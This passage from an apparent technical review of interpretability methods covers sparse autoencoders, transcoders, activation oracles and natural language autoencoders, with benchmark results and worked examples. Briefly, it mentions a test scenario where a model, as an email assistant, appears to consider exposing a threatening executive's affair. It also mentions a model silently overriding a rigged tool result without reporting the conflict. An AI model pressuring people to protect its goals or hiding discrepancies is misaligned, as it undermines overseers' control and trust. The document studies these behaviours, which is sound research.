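In the harder setting, all four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance. They could do this without the rare features because the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all occurrences, given the range of frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose. This imbalance doesn't explain the failures in the easier setting, where the three weaker types explained about 67 per cent of the variance while finding almost none of the right directions.

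Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active features, which leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find. The advantage did not carry over to a real language model, so they regard it as an artefact of the simplified data.

For the tests on real activations, they trained SAEs with 73,728 features on the middle of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. A frozen decoder has random directions that never change. A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A frozen encoder fixes at random what each feature responds to, so training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

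The restricted versions came surprisingly close to the full SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automatic interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best detects a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures its accuracy. Causal editing transfers features from one city's activation to another's and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan, for example, without changing the language it associates with the city.

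No restricted version achieved all of these scores, however. The results for BatchTopK were:

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Calling these dictionaries random also overstates the result. Interpretability and sparse probing depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder decides, and the first two restricted versions have a fully trained encoder. The soft-frozen decoder can learn a good deal as well. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction r is almost perpendicular to any given feature f. The direction

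d = 0.8 r + 0.6 f

stays within the limit and still has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with f, whereas two random directions typically overlap by about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any direction starting within 0.8 of a particular feature is below 10^−315. That rules out a close match, but not a partial one like this. On the other hand, raising the limit to 0.95 left sparse probing at 0.64 and causal editing at 0.68, so the benchmark scores depended little on how far the directions could move.

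The frozen encoder is the hardest result to dismiss. Guessing would score 0.50 on sparse probing. The frozen encoder's features, which respond to random patterns, beat that by about 0.14, compared with 0.22 for the full SAE. Korznikov and colleagues argue that among tens of thousands of random features, some will match a concept by chance. The same encoder did worse on interpretability, where only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7.

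### Are the benchmarks at fault?

Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) provides independent evidence that the methods are weak. Chanin ran the standard benchmark suite, SAEBench, five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. On single-feature probing, two SAEs have to differ by about 0.035 before a single run of each can reliably tell them apart, and the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that. For automatic interpretability the threshold was 0.016, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is more likely to be real.

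Korznikov and colleagues also repeated most of their tests with three seeds, on two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B. The full SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Full training usually seems to help, but by much less than one would expect if the benchmarks measured whether an SAE had found the model's features.

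Chanin found a worse fault in two benchmarks that remove features and measure the effect on probes. The benchmarks' scores could fall as an SAE trained for longer. A newer version of sparse probing, with 113 datasets instead of five, was far less noisy but still didn't reliably distinguish variants of the same type of SAE.

Automatic interpretability tests whether the passages that activate a feature have something in common, but not whether the feature is active on other passages of the same kind. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new passages similar to those that activated each feature. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages. Human judges rated 79 per cent of the passages that failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the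 originals, compared with 83 per cent for genuine examples, so the quality of the new passages does not explain the failures. A feature named "harmful requests" may therefore respond to only some harmful requests. Sensitivity, the share of similar passages that activate a feature, also fell on average as dictionaries grew, so the problem lies partly in the features as well as in the scores.

### Features that change with the random seed

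If an SAE finds the features that a model uses, training it again should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

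Only 30 per cent of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42 per cent for smaller SAEs on a layer of Pythia-160M. When nine SAEs were compared on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The proportion of shared features was lower for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features that the model uses.

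Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They report an average similarity of about 0.80 between paired features from TopK SAEs on a language model, given suitable choices in design and training. This is compatible with a good deal of disagreement, since 60 per cent perfect matches and 40 per cent matches at 0.5 would also average 0.80. Song and colleagues also give conditions under which the features must be unique, apart from their order and scale. The main one is that no two different sparse codes produce the same activation:

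if A c = A c′, then c = c′

Here A is the dictionary, and c and c′ each have at most k active features. The training data must also cover enough combinations of features. For a dictionary of F features, the theorem uses k·C(F, k)² examples, where C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. With 16 features and k = 3, that is 940,800 examples. Song and colleagues recovered features with a similarity of 0.97 to the true ones from 50,000 examples, so the requirement is stricter than necessary in practice. For a dictionary with thousands of features, no dataset could come close to the required size.

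The type of SAE also affects consistency, but researchers disagree about which type is most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK far more consistent than a standard ReLU SAE in a synthetic test, while Paulo and Belrose found ReLU more consistent on real models. A training method proposed in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) also produced more consistent features than TopK.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the largest study of whether features reappear across SAEs. They matched features by their decoder directions alone, a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, while about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. Even with ten times as much training, about 8 per cent remained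 unstable.

The individual directions of the unstable features differed between SAEs, but together they lay in much the same part of the activation space in every SAE, so they were not simply noise. For example, suppose a model represents something as a position on a circle, and one SAE covers it with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, while another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The closest directions are 60 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match, even though both sets span the same plane and neither is more correct than the other. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic data, but they don't claim that it explains every unstable feature.

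Stability also distinguishes a trained model from a random one, which interpretability scores can fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the proportion of stable features fell sharply, but features could still get high interpretability scores. In the trained model, removing a random selection of stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

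### How a transcoder can memorise its training data

Transcoders have another problem, because their loss doesn't require them to compute a layer's output the way the layer does. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal and explicitly preliminary note from Anthropic, gives an example small enough to check.

The layer in the example returns the absolute value of each number in its input, using two neurons for each:

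|x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

In the training data, each number is usually zero and otherwise random between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data finds almost exactly the same two features for each number. Olah then replaced about 5 per cent of the inputs with copies of a single one:

p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

The layer does nothing special with p, but the transcoder learned a special feature for it, which adds

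p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output. This feature is active on p and writes p. The ordinary features for the first three numbers shifted so that they were no longer active on p.

A hand-built version with three numbers shows what the transcoder gains. The special feature is ReLU(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 − 2). The ordinary feature ReLU(x_1) becomes ReLU(x_1 − 0.6x_2 − 0.6x_3), and the other two ordinary features change in the same way. The features for negative numbers stay the same.

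| Input | Correct output | Active features, faithful version | Output, memorising version | Active features, memorising version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) | 1 | (0.8, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | (0.4, 0.4, 0) | 2 |
| (0, −0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 1 | (0.3, 0.5, 0.3) | 3 |

Both versions are right on the repeated input, but the memorising version needs one active feature instead of three. Olah's sparsity penalty is close to a count of active features. If each active feature adds α to the loss, memorising lowers the loss by 2α whenever p appears, or by 2αr on average if p makes up a share r of the data. Memorising also causes errors and extra active features on other inputs, as the last two rows show, so it lowers the total loss only when αr is large enough. This fits Olah's experiments, in which the product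 of the repetition and the sparsity penalty determined whether memorising features formed.

The text used to train real transcoders contains many repeated passages, such as licences and famous quotations. A feature for one of these passages might be faithful to the model, because language models memorise text too. But we can't tell from the transcoder's reconstruction error whether the model has memorised the passage or only the transcoder has.

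### Matching derivatives as well as outputs

Olah's proposed remedy is to compare how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes. At p, a small increase in x_1 should raise only the first output. In the memorising version it raises all three, because the special feature always writes the whole of p. The two matrices of derivatives (Jacobians) for the hand-built example are:

J_layer = [1 0 0; 0 1 0; 0 0 1]

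J_transcoder = [1 1 1; 1 1 1; 1 1 1]

The two Jacobians differ in six entries, so the squared difference ‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖² is 6, even though the outputs are identical. Adding this difference to the training loss removes the reward for memorising. Calculating full Jacobians for a large model would take a lot of compute, but multiplying both by a random vector and comparing the results takes little, and gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. In Olah's example, this eliminated the special feature, though some ordinary features remained slightly off.

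It is unclear how well the remedy would work in a real model. A transcoder could get around it by adding barely active features with large weights, which change the derivatives but add little to the sparsity penalty. Superposition is another difficulty. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the layer's Jacobian contains traces of all of them, and a good explanation should leave those traces out. Olah therefore recommends moving closer to the layer's Jacobian without trying to match it exactly.

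### Skipped steps in cross-layer transcoders

Olah notes that ordinary transcoders can't differ much from the model's own computation, because each replaces only one layer and has to match the model's actual activations after every step. The cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues used for their attribution graphs can differ more, since one feature can write to many later layers.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the risk with a hand-built two-layer network. The network takes four binary inputs, a, b, c and d, and outputs yes if a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer makes the two comparisons, and its second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 input combinations without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each detected one of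 the four combinations that give a yes, and wrote the final answer directly. In effect, the transcoder replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. Ordinary transcoders trained on the same network did learn the second step.

The usual sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. It depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all of a feature's output vectors. A feature that writes equally strongly to nine layers therefore incurs only three times the penalty of one that writes to a single layer, while nine separate single-layer features would incur nine times the penalty.

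A lookup table is easy to learn for 16 inputs and may be impossible to learn for a language model's inputs, but there are signs of the same tendency in real models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers, whereas ordinary transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer.

### Testing individual features

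The best defence of a particular feature is an intervention with a specific predicted result. This also avoids the problem of random transformers, which have no meaningful behaviour for a feature to affect. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* includes such a test on Gemma-2-2B, which has memorised the MIT licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or".

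The researchers found two groups of features in ordinary transcoders. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The verb features were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists, and in none of 20 control prompts. Pushing them in the opposite direction made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". This had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up, so the features are not just records of the memorised text. The cross-layer transcoder had no matching features, and in its graph the model appeared to simply look the passage up.

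This is good evidence that the verb features correspond to something the model uses, but it doesn't show which graph is right overall. The researchers acknowledge that the model may rely on a lookup here, in which case the ordinary transcoders would have added steps that don't exist.

A successful intervention also needs a baseline. In Korznikov and colleagues' causal-editing test, which trains a mask to choose which features to transfer, even dictionaries with fixed random directions scored 0.55. A well-chosen combination of poor features can evidently produce some of the right changes. The licence experiment is harder to pass this way because it changes a few features that the researchers had already interpreted.

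*What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) applies several of these checks to a transformer built for particle physics. It compares SAEs trained on the network with SAEs trained on an untrained copy and on shuffled activations. As with language models, the standard measures of SAE quality did not distinguish the trained network from these controls. The researchers therefore also compared them by testing whether each feature has a causal effect, corresponds to a known physical quantity, and reappears with other random seeds.

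## Do language-model explainers report the model's knowledge or their own?

A sparse autoencoder can produce features that reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. A language-model explainer's descriptions can have the same problem, and they can also include facts from the explainer's own knowledge. For example, the explainer can mention the yen when the activation represented only Japan.

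*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* defines information as privileged if researchers can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by using the model from outside, for example by prompting it. An explainer that only repeats or elaborates on the prompt tells the researcher little, because the researcher already has the prompt.

### Answering without the activations

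The most direct check is to withhold the activations. The 2026 paper reused Pan and colleagues' six fact-finding tasks, such as naming a country's currency, to compare an explainer trained on LatentQA, untrained patching, and the same language model given only the input text and the question. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy averaged 0.64 for the trained explainer, 0.38 for patching and 0.64 for the text-only model. With Ministral 8B, the averages were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68.

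The scoring favoured patching because it allowed 32 attempts per activation, while the trained explainer had one. The researchers inserted each activation at every layer of Llama in turn and counted the answer as correct if any of the 32 outputs contained it. Patching was also unstable. The average for Llama rose from 0.38 to 0.49, still below the text-only score, when the researchers ran the same patches one after another instead of in parallel.

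The explainers could only get the country or athlete in each question from the activations, so these results don't show that they ignored the activations. They may also have been reading the target's knowledge, even though the scores were equal. The text-only model was the same model as the target, so it had the same knowledge, and a perfect reader of the target's knowledge might score no higher. The tasks can therefore show whether an activation still contains the input, but not what the target model added to it.

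Using an explainer from a different model family would separate the explainer's knowledge from the model's, but this hardly worked. When the researchers trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, its accuracy was between 0 and 0.20 on the six tasks.

### Rebuilding the prompt

An explainer could pass such tests by text inversion, which means reconstructing the input and answering from that text. To test whether this is enough, the researchers split the process into two steps. They first trained a copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages from a web-search dataset to turn layer-15 activations back into text. They then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama, which received no activations.

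With the activations of every token, the rebuilt text was almost identical to the original. It scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping wording. The table shows the accuracy of the answers for Llama:

| Fact requested | Trained explainer | Untrained patching | Original text only | Rebuilt text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country of a food | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
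| Position of an athlete | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Sport of an athlete | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The trained explainer did better than the text-only model on the two questions about athletes. This could be a sign of privileged information, but the explainer had also learned to answer briefly, and an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens.

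Patching uses a single activation, which makes the text much harder to rebuild. The reconstructions kept the sentence structure but lost the details. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Even so, answers based on the best reconstructions were right about 30 per cent of the time. Patching still did better on athletes and stars, where the reconstructions presumably lost the name.

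The experiment shows that text inversion is sufficient for most of these scores, not that the explainers work this way.

### When the explainer and the target know different facts

A better test gives the target model knowledge that the explainer lacks. The researchers invented people with six attributes each, including a country and a favourite food, and fine-tuned the target on their biographies and on interviews with them. They made three versions of the data. In the original version, the attributes fit the associations of the person's name, so that someone with a Japanese name might come from Japan. In the shuffled version, the same attributes were randomly reassigned. In the fantasy version, both the names and the attributes were made up. The explainer had learned to read activations from LatentQA but had never seen any of these people. Its accuracy with Llama was:

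| Version | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The 0.72 for countries is less impressive when compared with the score for the shuffled version. If the explainer had been reading what the target had learned, shuffling should have made little difference. But when the explainer received activations from the target trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original attributes better than the ones that target had learned. It evidently guessed the attributes from the names. The researchers confirmed that the target had learned the fantasy facts, so a failure to learn them can't explain the zeros in the last row.

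The researchers then trained the explainer on the fantasy facts as well, using 200 people and at most ten possible values for each attribute. The target was either a model that had also been trained on these facts or an ordinary Llama that had not.

| Attribute | Patching, both know | Patching, only explainer knows | Trained explainer, both know | Trained explainer, only explainer knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
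| Country | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Food | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Music | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Sport | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Board game | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Removing the knowledge from the target did not lower the average accuracy of either method. The paper argues that a faithful explainer would have scored zero when the target knew nothing, which is too strict because an explainer that knows the ten possible answers will sometimes guess right, and patching gets many attempts. But guessing can't explain why the target's knowledge made no visible difference to accuracy.

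Avoiding training therefore did not remove the problem. Patching fits no parameters to activations, yet it produced facts unknown to the target about as readily as the trained explainer did. These facts came from the weights of the language model that decoded the activations, and both methods need such a model. The logit lens is less prone to this problem because it uses only the final norm and W_U, so it has no layers that could look up biographical facts. Patching into an unmodified copy of the target at least ensures that the target knows the facts in the reply, though not that it used them on the original prompt.

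All of these experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, and most involved questions about simple facts. Explainers with broader training have done somewhat better. The activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues recovered a secret word from a model that had learned to hint at the word but never say it. In one example, the user asks for the word and the model refuses. The text therefore contains no clues to the word, but the oracle still identifies it. This is good evidence that an explainer can sometimes report privileged information.

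### Why oracles are hard to evaluate

A correct answer from an activation oracle is ambiguous whenever someone could have inferred it from the text. Bauer and colleagues call this a major frustration, because an oracle that rebuilds the text can score as well as one that truly reads the model's state. They recommend writing test questions that a good oracle should be able to answer but that should be hard for a model given only the text, then testing the text-only model to confirm this.

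Even the AObench test that uses identical tokens from different contexts rules out only the simplest form of inversion. An oracle might still pass it by recovering some of the earlier text that attention carried into the activations.

Another of their tests is to explain why a model is about to abandon its current line of reasoning. An original oracle for Qwen3-8B scored 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last activation and 2.10 when it received the last 50. Qwen3-8B itself, given the full text and the same question, did about as well as the oracle with 20 activations and worse than the oracle with 50. But the oracle had extensive training in answering questions like this, so a fairer comparison would give a text-only model the same training. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in their project, and found similar performance, though they don't consider the result strong evidence.

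Such a tie would be hard to interpret, because the text-only model starts as a copy of the target and can compute the same activations internally. Bauer and colleagues argue that oracles would still be useful for checking whether a particular activation contains some information, and for auditing a model that differs from the explainer. But they would be no better than a text-only model for routine monitoring.

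*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* proposes a more direct control for whose knowledge the explainer reports. Researchers would collect inputs that the explainer and the target answer differently, then check whether the explainer switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations. Fine-tuning one of the models or choosing models with different training cutoffs would create such disagreements.

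A poor scoring method can also hide information that an oracle has. Oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. But when Bauer and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", it ranked a sycophantic case above a non-sycophantic one 83 per cent of the time.

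Repeated sampling can help a user assess a single answer. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues' accuracy was 46.6 per cent without filtering. When they drew ten answers per case and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3 per cent, but only 19.4 per cent of cases remained. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared five ways of estimating confidence on the same kind of task in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, using four oracles of 8 to 27 billion parameters. Having the oracle score each possible word worked best if the user could list the words in advance. For free-text answers, agreement among twenty samples gave the best-calibrated confidence. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless.

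Agreement shows that an answer is stable, but not where it comes from. An explainer that infers a person's country from their name would probably give the same wrong answer every time.

### Confabulation in natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder confabulates even though no question prompts it towards a particular answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from each explanation and compare them with the text. Haiku judged 64 per cent of claims about themes plausible, but only 28 per cent of claims about entities and 24 per cent of claims about details, such as supposed quotations. Most of the false claims were related to the text. For example, an explanation might correctly identify the subject as Korean dynastic records but name a king the text never mentions.

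The smaller, publicly available autoencoders seem to be worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four that Anthropic had released, for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in their explanations were contradicted or unsupported by the text. This measure can count correct claims as errors, because a claim about what the model expects next could accurately describe the activation without having any support in the text so far. But many of the errors are clearly invented. For example, one passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation gave Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

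The same explanations were useful. A language model that saw only the explanation could answer questions about the passage's topic, tense and other properties with 79 to 86 per cent accuracy, and could pick the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. The invented names, for instance, correctly convey that the sentence is giving someone's real name.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but Lek and colleagues, who trained autoencoders for three open-weight models, found that it rose. The correlation between FVE and an index of unsupported claims and bad writing was 0.78 to 0.96. The explanations also became more specific, so they can evidently become more informative and less truthful at once. To measure specificity, Lek and colleagues used pairs of similar passages with different answers, such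 as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They divided the probability that a reader model gave to the right answer after reading the matching explanation by the probability it gave after reading the other passage's explanation. The typical ratio rose from about two or three at the warm start to between three and eleven.

The reward allows for false claims that are related to the right topic. Naming the wrong Korean king, for example, still helps the reconstructor because the name points towards Korean history. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction most, followed by false but related claims, then unrelated ones. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* adds that training scores an explanation against a single activation, not a set of alternatives, so the explanation need not rule out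 competing accounts.

Some true information, on the other hand, earns no reward. Lek and colleagues give an example in which the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). An explanation that excludes the last two is informative, but the two that remain still average to zero. If the reconstructor returns the unit vector u, whose first coordinate is u_1, its expected squared error is

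½(2 − 2u_1) + ½(2 + 2u_1) = 2

which is the same as with no explanation. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the explanation now settles which is right and earns a reward. In the three models, Flow-NLA kept substantial gains in usefulness while limiting the growth of unsupported claims. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still reward unsupported wording.

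### Starting an autoencoder on false descriptions

Before its main training, an autoencoder learns from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. A study that Lek and colleagues cite tested whether the main training would correct wrong guesses. The study used Qwen2.5-7B and changed what Claude wrote, but kept the rest of the method the same.

Reinforcement learning almost entirely removed irrelevant additions. In one version, every description ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer learned to copy the sentence, but reinforcement learning had removed it within 100 of about 780 rounds. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. After 100 rounds, 9 per cent of explanations still mentioned the city, and after 200 rounds, 0.6 per cent did. This is probably because explanations are limited to 150 tokens,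 and a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor.

False descriptions were a different matter. The researchers told Claude to write statements that were related to the passage but untrue. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft began in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. The results were:

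| Measure | Normal descriptions | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started on false descriptions reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, even though 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible, meaning that Claude Opus 4.8 judged them untrue of the passage. Reinforcement learning made its claims very slightly more plausible, but made the normal autoencoder's claims much less plausible.

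The percentages may not apply to larger models. The researchers tested one small model and used a fifth of the usual number of documents. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made far more plausible claims, although its FVE was only 0.61. The comparison still shows that the truthfulness of the finished explanations depends heavily on the descriptions used at the start.

Almost entirely false text can lead to a good reconstruction, and the last token seems to be part of the reason. The final paragraph of an explanation usually describes the token that the activation came from, and Claude nearly always quoted this token correctly even when told to make everything false. In *Some observations about NLA explanations*, removing the final paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two had hardly any effect. When the warm-start researchers trained an autoencoder on final paragraphs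 alone, it reached an FVE of 0.67.

In a quick follow-up, they trained the verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens of the passage. It quoted poorly, and the FVE after the warm start was only 0.19. Reinforcement learning then raised the FVE to 0.67. The resulting text loosely imitated the passage, getting most of the details wrong but often getting the last word right. This fits Bazzani and Mossing's finding that the last few tokens are enough to reconstruct most of an activation.

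The false claims may also contribute. Claude's inventions varied with the passage, so the reconstructor could have learned which inventions go with which subjects. Both accounts fit the results, and under either one, most of an explanation's content could be wrong.

If explanations succeed mostly by conveying the last token and the general subject, they may also reveal little about the model's thinking. *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, an interim report on an independently developed autoencoder, states that the autoencoder's outputs are usually guesses about the surrounding context. *Some observations about NLA explanations* reports a similar problem with the open-weight versions but finds the explanations from Claude models much better.

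### Repetition and outside evidence

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend that users of these autoencoders read explanations for their themes and give more weight to claims that recur across tokens. They generated explanations for the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often the claims made at the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. Neighbouring activations share much of their context, so a real theme should recur, while an invented detail may change each time. They also considered checking a claim by deleting it and seeing whether the reconstructor's error rises, but found this too noisy to be reliable for individual claims.

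Researchers have validated both methods only on claims about the text, where the right answer is known. Users most need to check claims about the model's thinking, and these may not follow the same pattern. Repetition would also not reveal an assumption that the verbalizer makes at every token.

Evidence from other methods is stronger. In one case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 on the original problem influenced the answer more than the tool's output did. The graph has errors too, but it doesn't depend on the verbalizer's general knowledge, so the two methods are unlikely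 to make the same mistake by chance.

Even a correct and surprising explanation can leave the source of its information unclear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had been trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Their autoencoder sometimes named the study, even for generic prompts, although its own training text didn't include those documents. But the verbalizer, the part that writes the explanations, had started as a copy of the altered model, so the information may have come from its own weights. Results from later layers suggest that the activations mattered too. Autoencoders trained on a later layer did not mention reward models, and earlier work had found no features for reward-model bias in later layers either. If those autoencoders also started from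 the altered model, as seems likely, knowledge in the weights alone can't explain the difference.

### The oracle lens

Another response is to change the training so that it rewards the explainer less for making false claims. In a natural language autoencoder, the reconstructor learns alongside the verbalizer and can adapt to the verbalizer's false claims. The oracle lens, described in an appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead trains the reconstructor first and then freezes it.

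The reconstructor learns to produce template vectors. To build the template for a word w, the researchers had Claude write passages that w would naturally continue, without using the word itself. They averaged the target model's activations at the ends of these passages to get μ_w, and calculated

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all such passages, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The resulting direction separates contexts in which the model is about to output w from other contexts. Nobody can build a template in advance for every possible phrase, so the reconstructor R learns to predict the vector from the phrase.

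With R frozen, reinforcement learning trains a second model, the oracle, to read an activation h and propose a set of K short phrases. The reconstruction must be a weighted sum of their vectors, with no negative weights:

h ≈ c_1 R(phrase_1) + c_2 R(phrase_2) + … + c_K R(phrase_K)

This prevents the oracle from developing a private code, as an ordinary autoencoder could. If the oracle wrote "mouse" wherever the activation represented a rabbit, R would still return the vector for "mouse" and the error would rise. A phrase unrelated to the activation should also get a weight near zero.

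The researchers built an oracle lens for Claude Haiku 4.5. In one test scenario, the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who threatens its goals is having an affair. With ten four-token phrases, the lens produced "expose his affair and" at an innocuous word in an email's sign-off. For a piece of faulty code, it produced "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the bug. At most tokens, though, the phrases are just likely continuations of the text.

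The reconstruction is much less complete than an autoencoder's. The phrases explain 31 per cent of the variance, but this figure was measured after a rescaling, so it is hard to compare directly with FVE. The researchers suggest that the lens may pick up only what the model is ready to put into words, whereas an autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the whole activation.

They suspect that the oracle lens confabulates less than natural language autoencoders, but they did not measure this. The design should work better against some errors than others. For example, two kings of the same dynasty probably have similar template vectors, so the oracle might be penalized only slightly for naming the wrong one. The lens also inherits the faults of its templates, which sometimes point to the model's final answer in early layers, before the model has reached it. The original oracle for Haiku 4.5 is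 not public, but *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) used a public version for Qwen3.6-27B, so other researchers could now measure that version's confabulation rate.

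## Which lens shows the model's intermediate steps?

The logit lens, tuned lens and Jacobian lens share the formula softmax(W_U norm(A h + b)) and differ only in A and b. The logit lens sets A to the identity matrix and b to zero, the tuned lens learns both through training, and the Jacobian lens calculates A from the model's own derivatives and sets b to zero. Comparing these three comes closer to isolating the effect of training. Language-model explainers and logit lenses differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to isolate it.

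### Training a map to match the output

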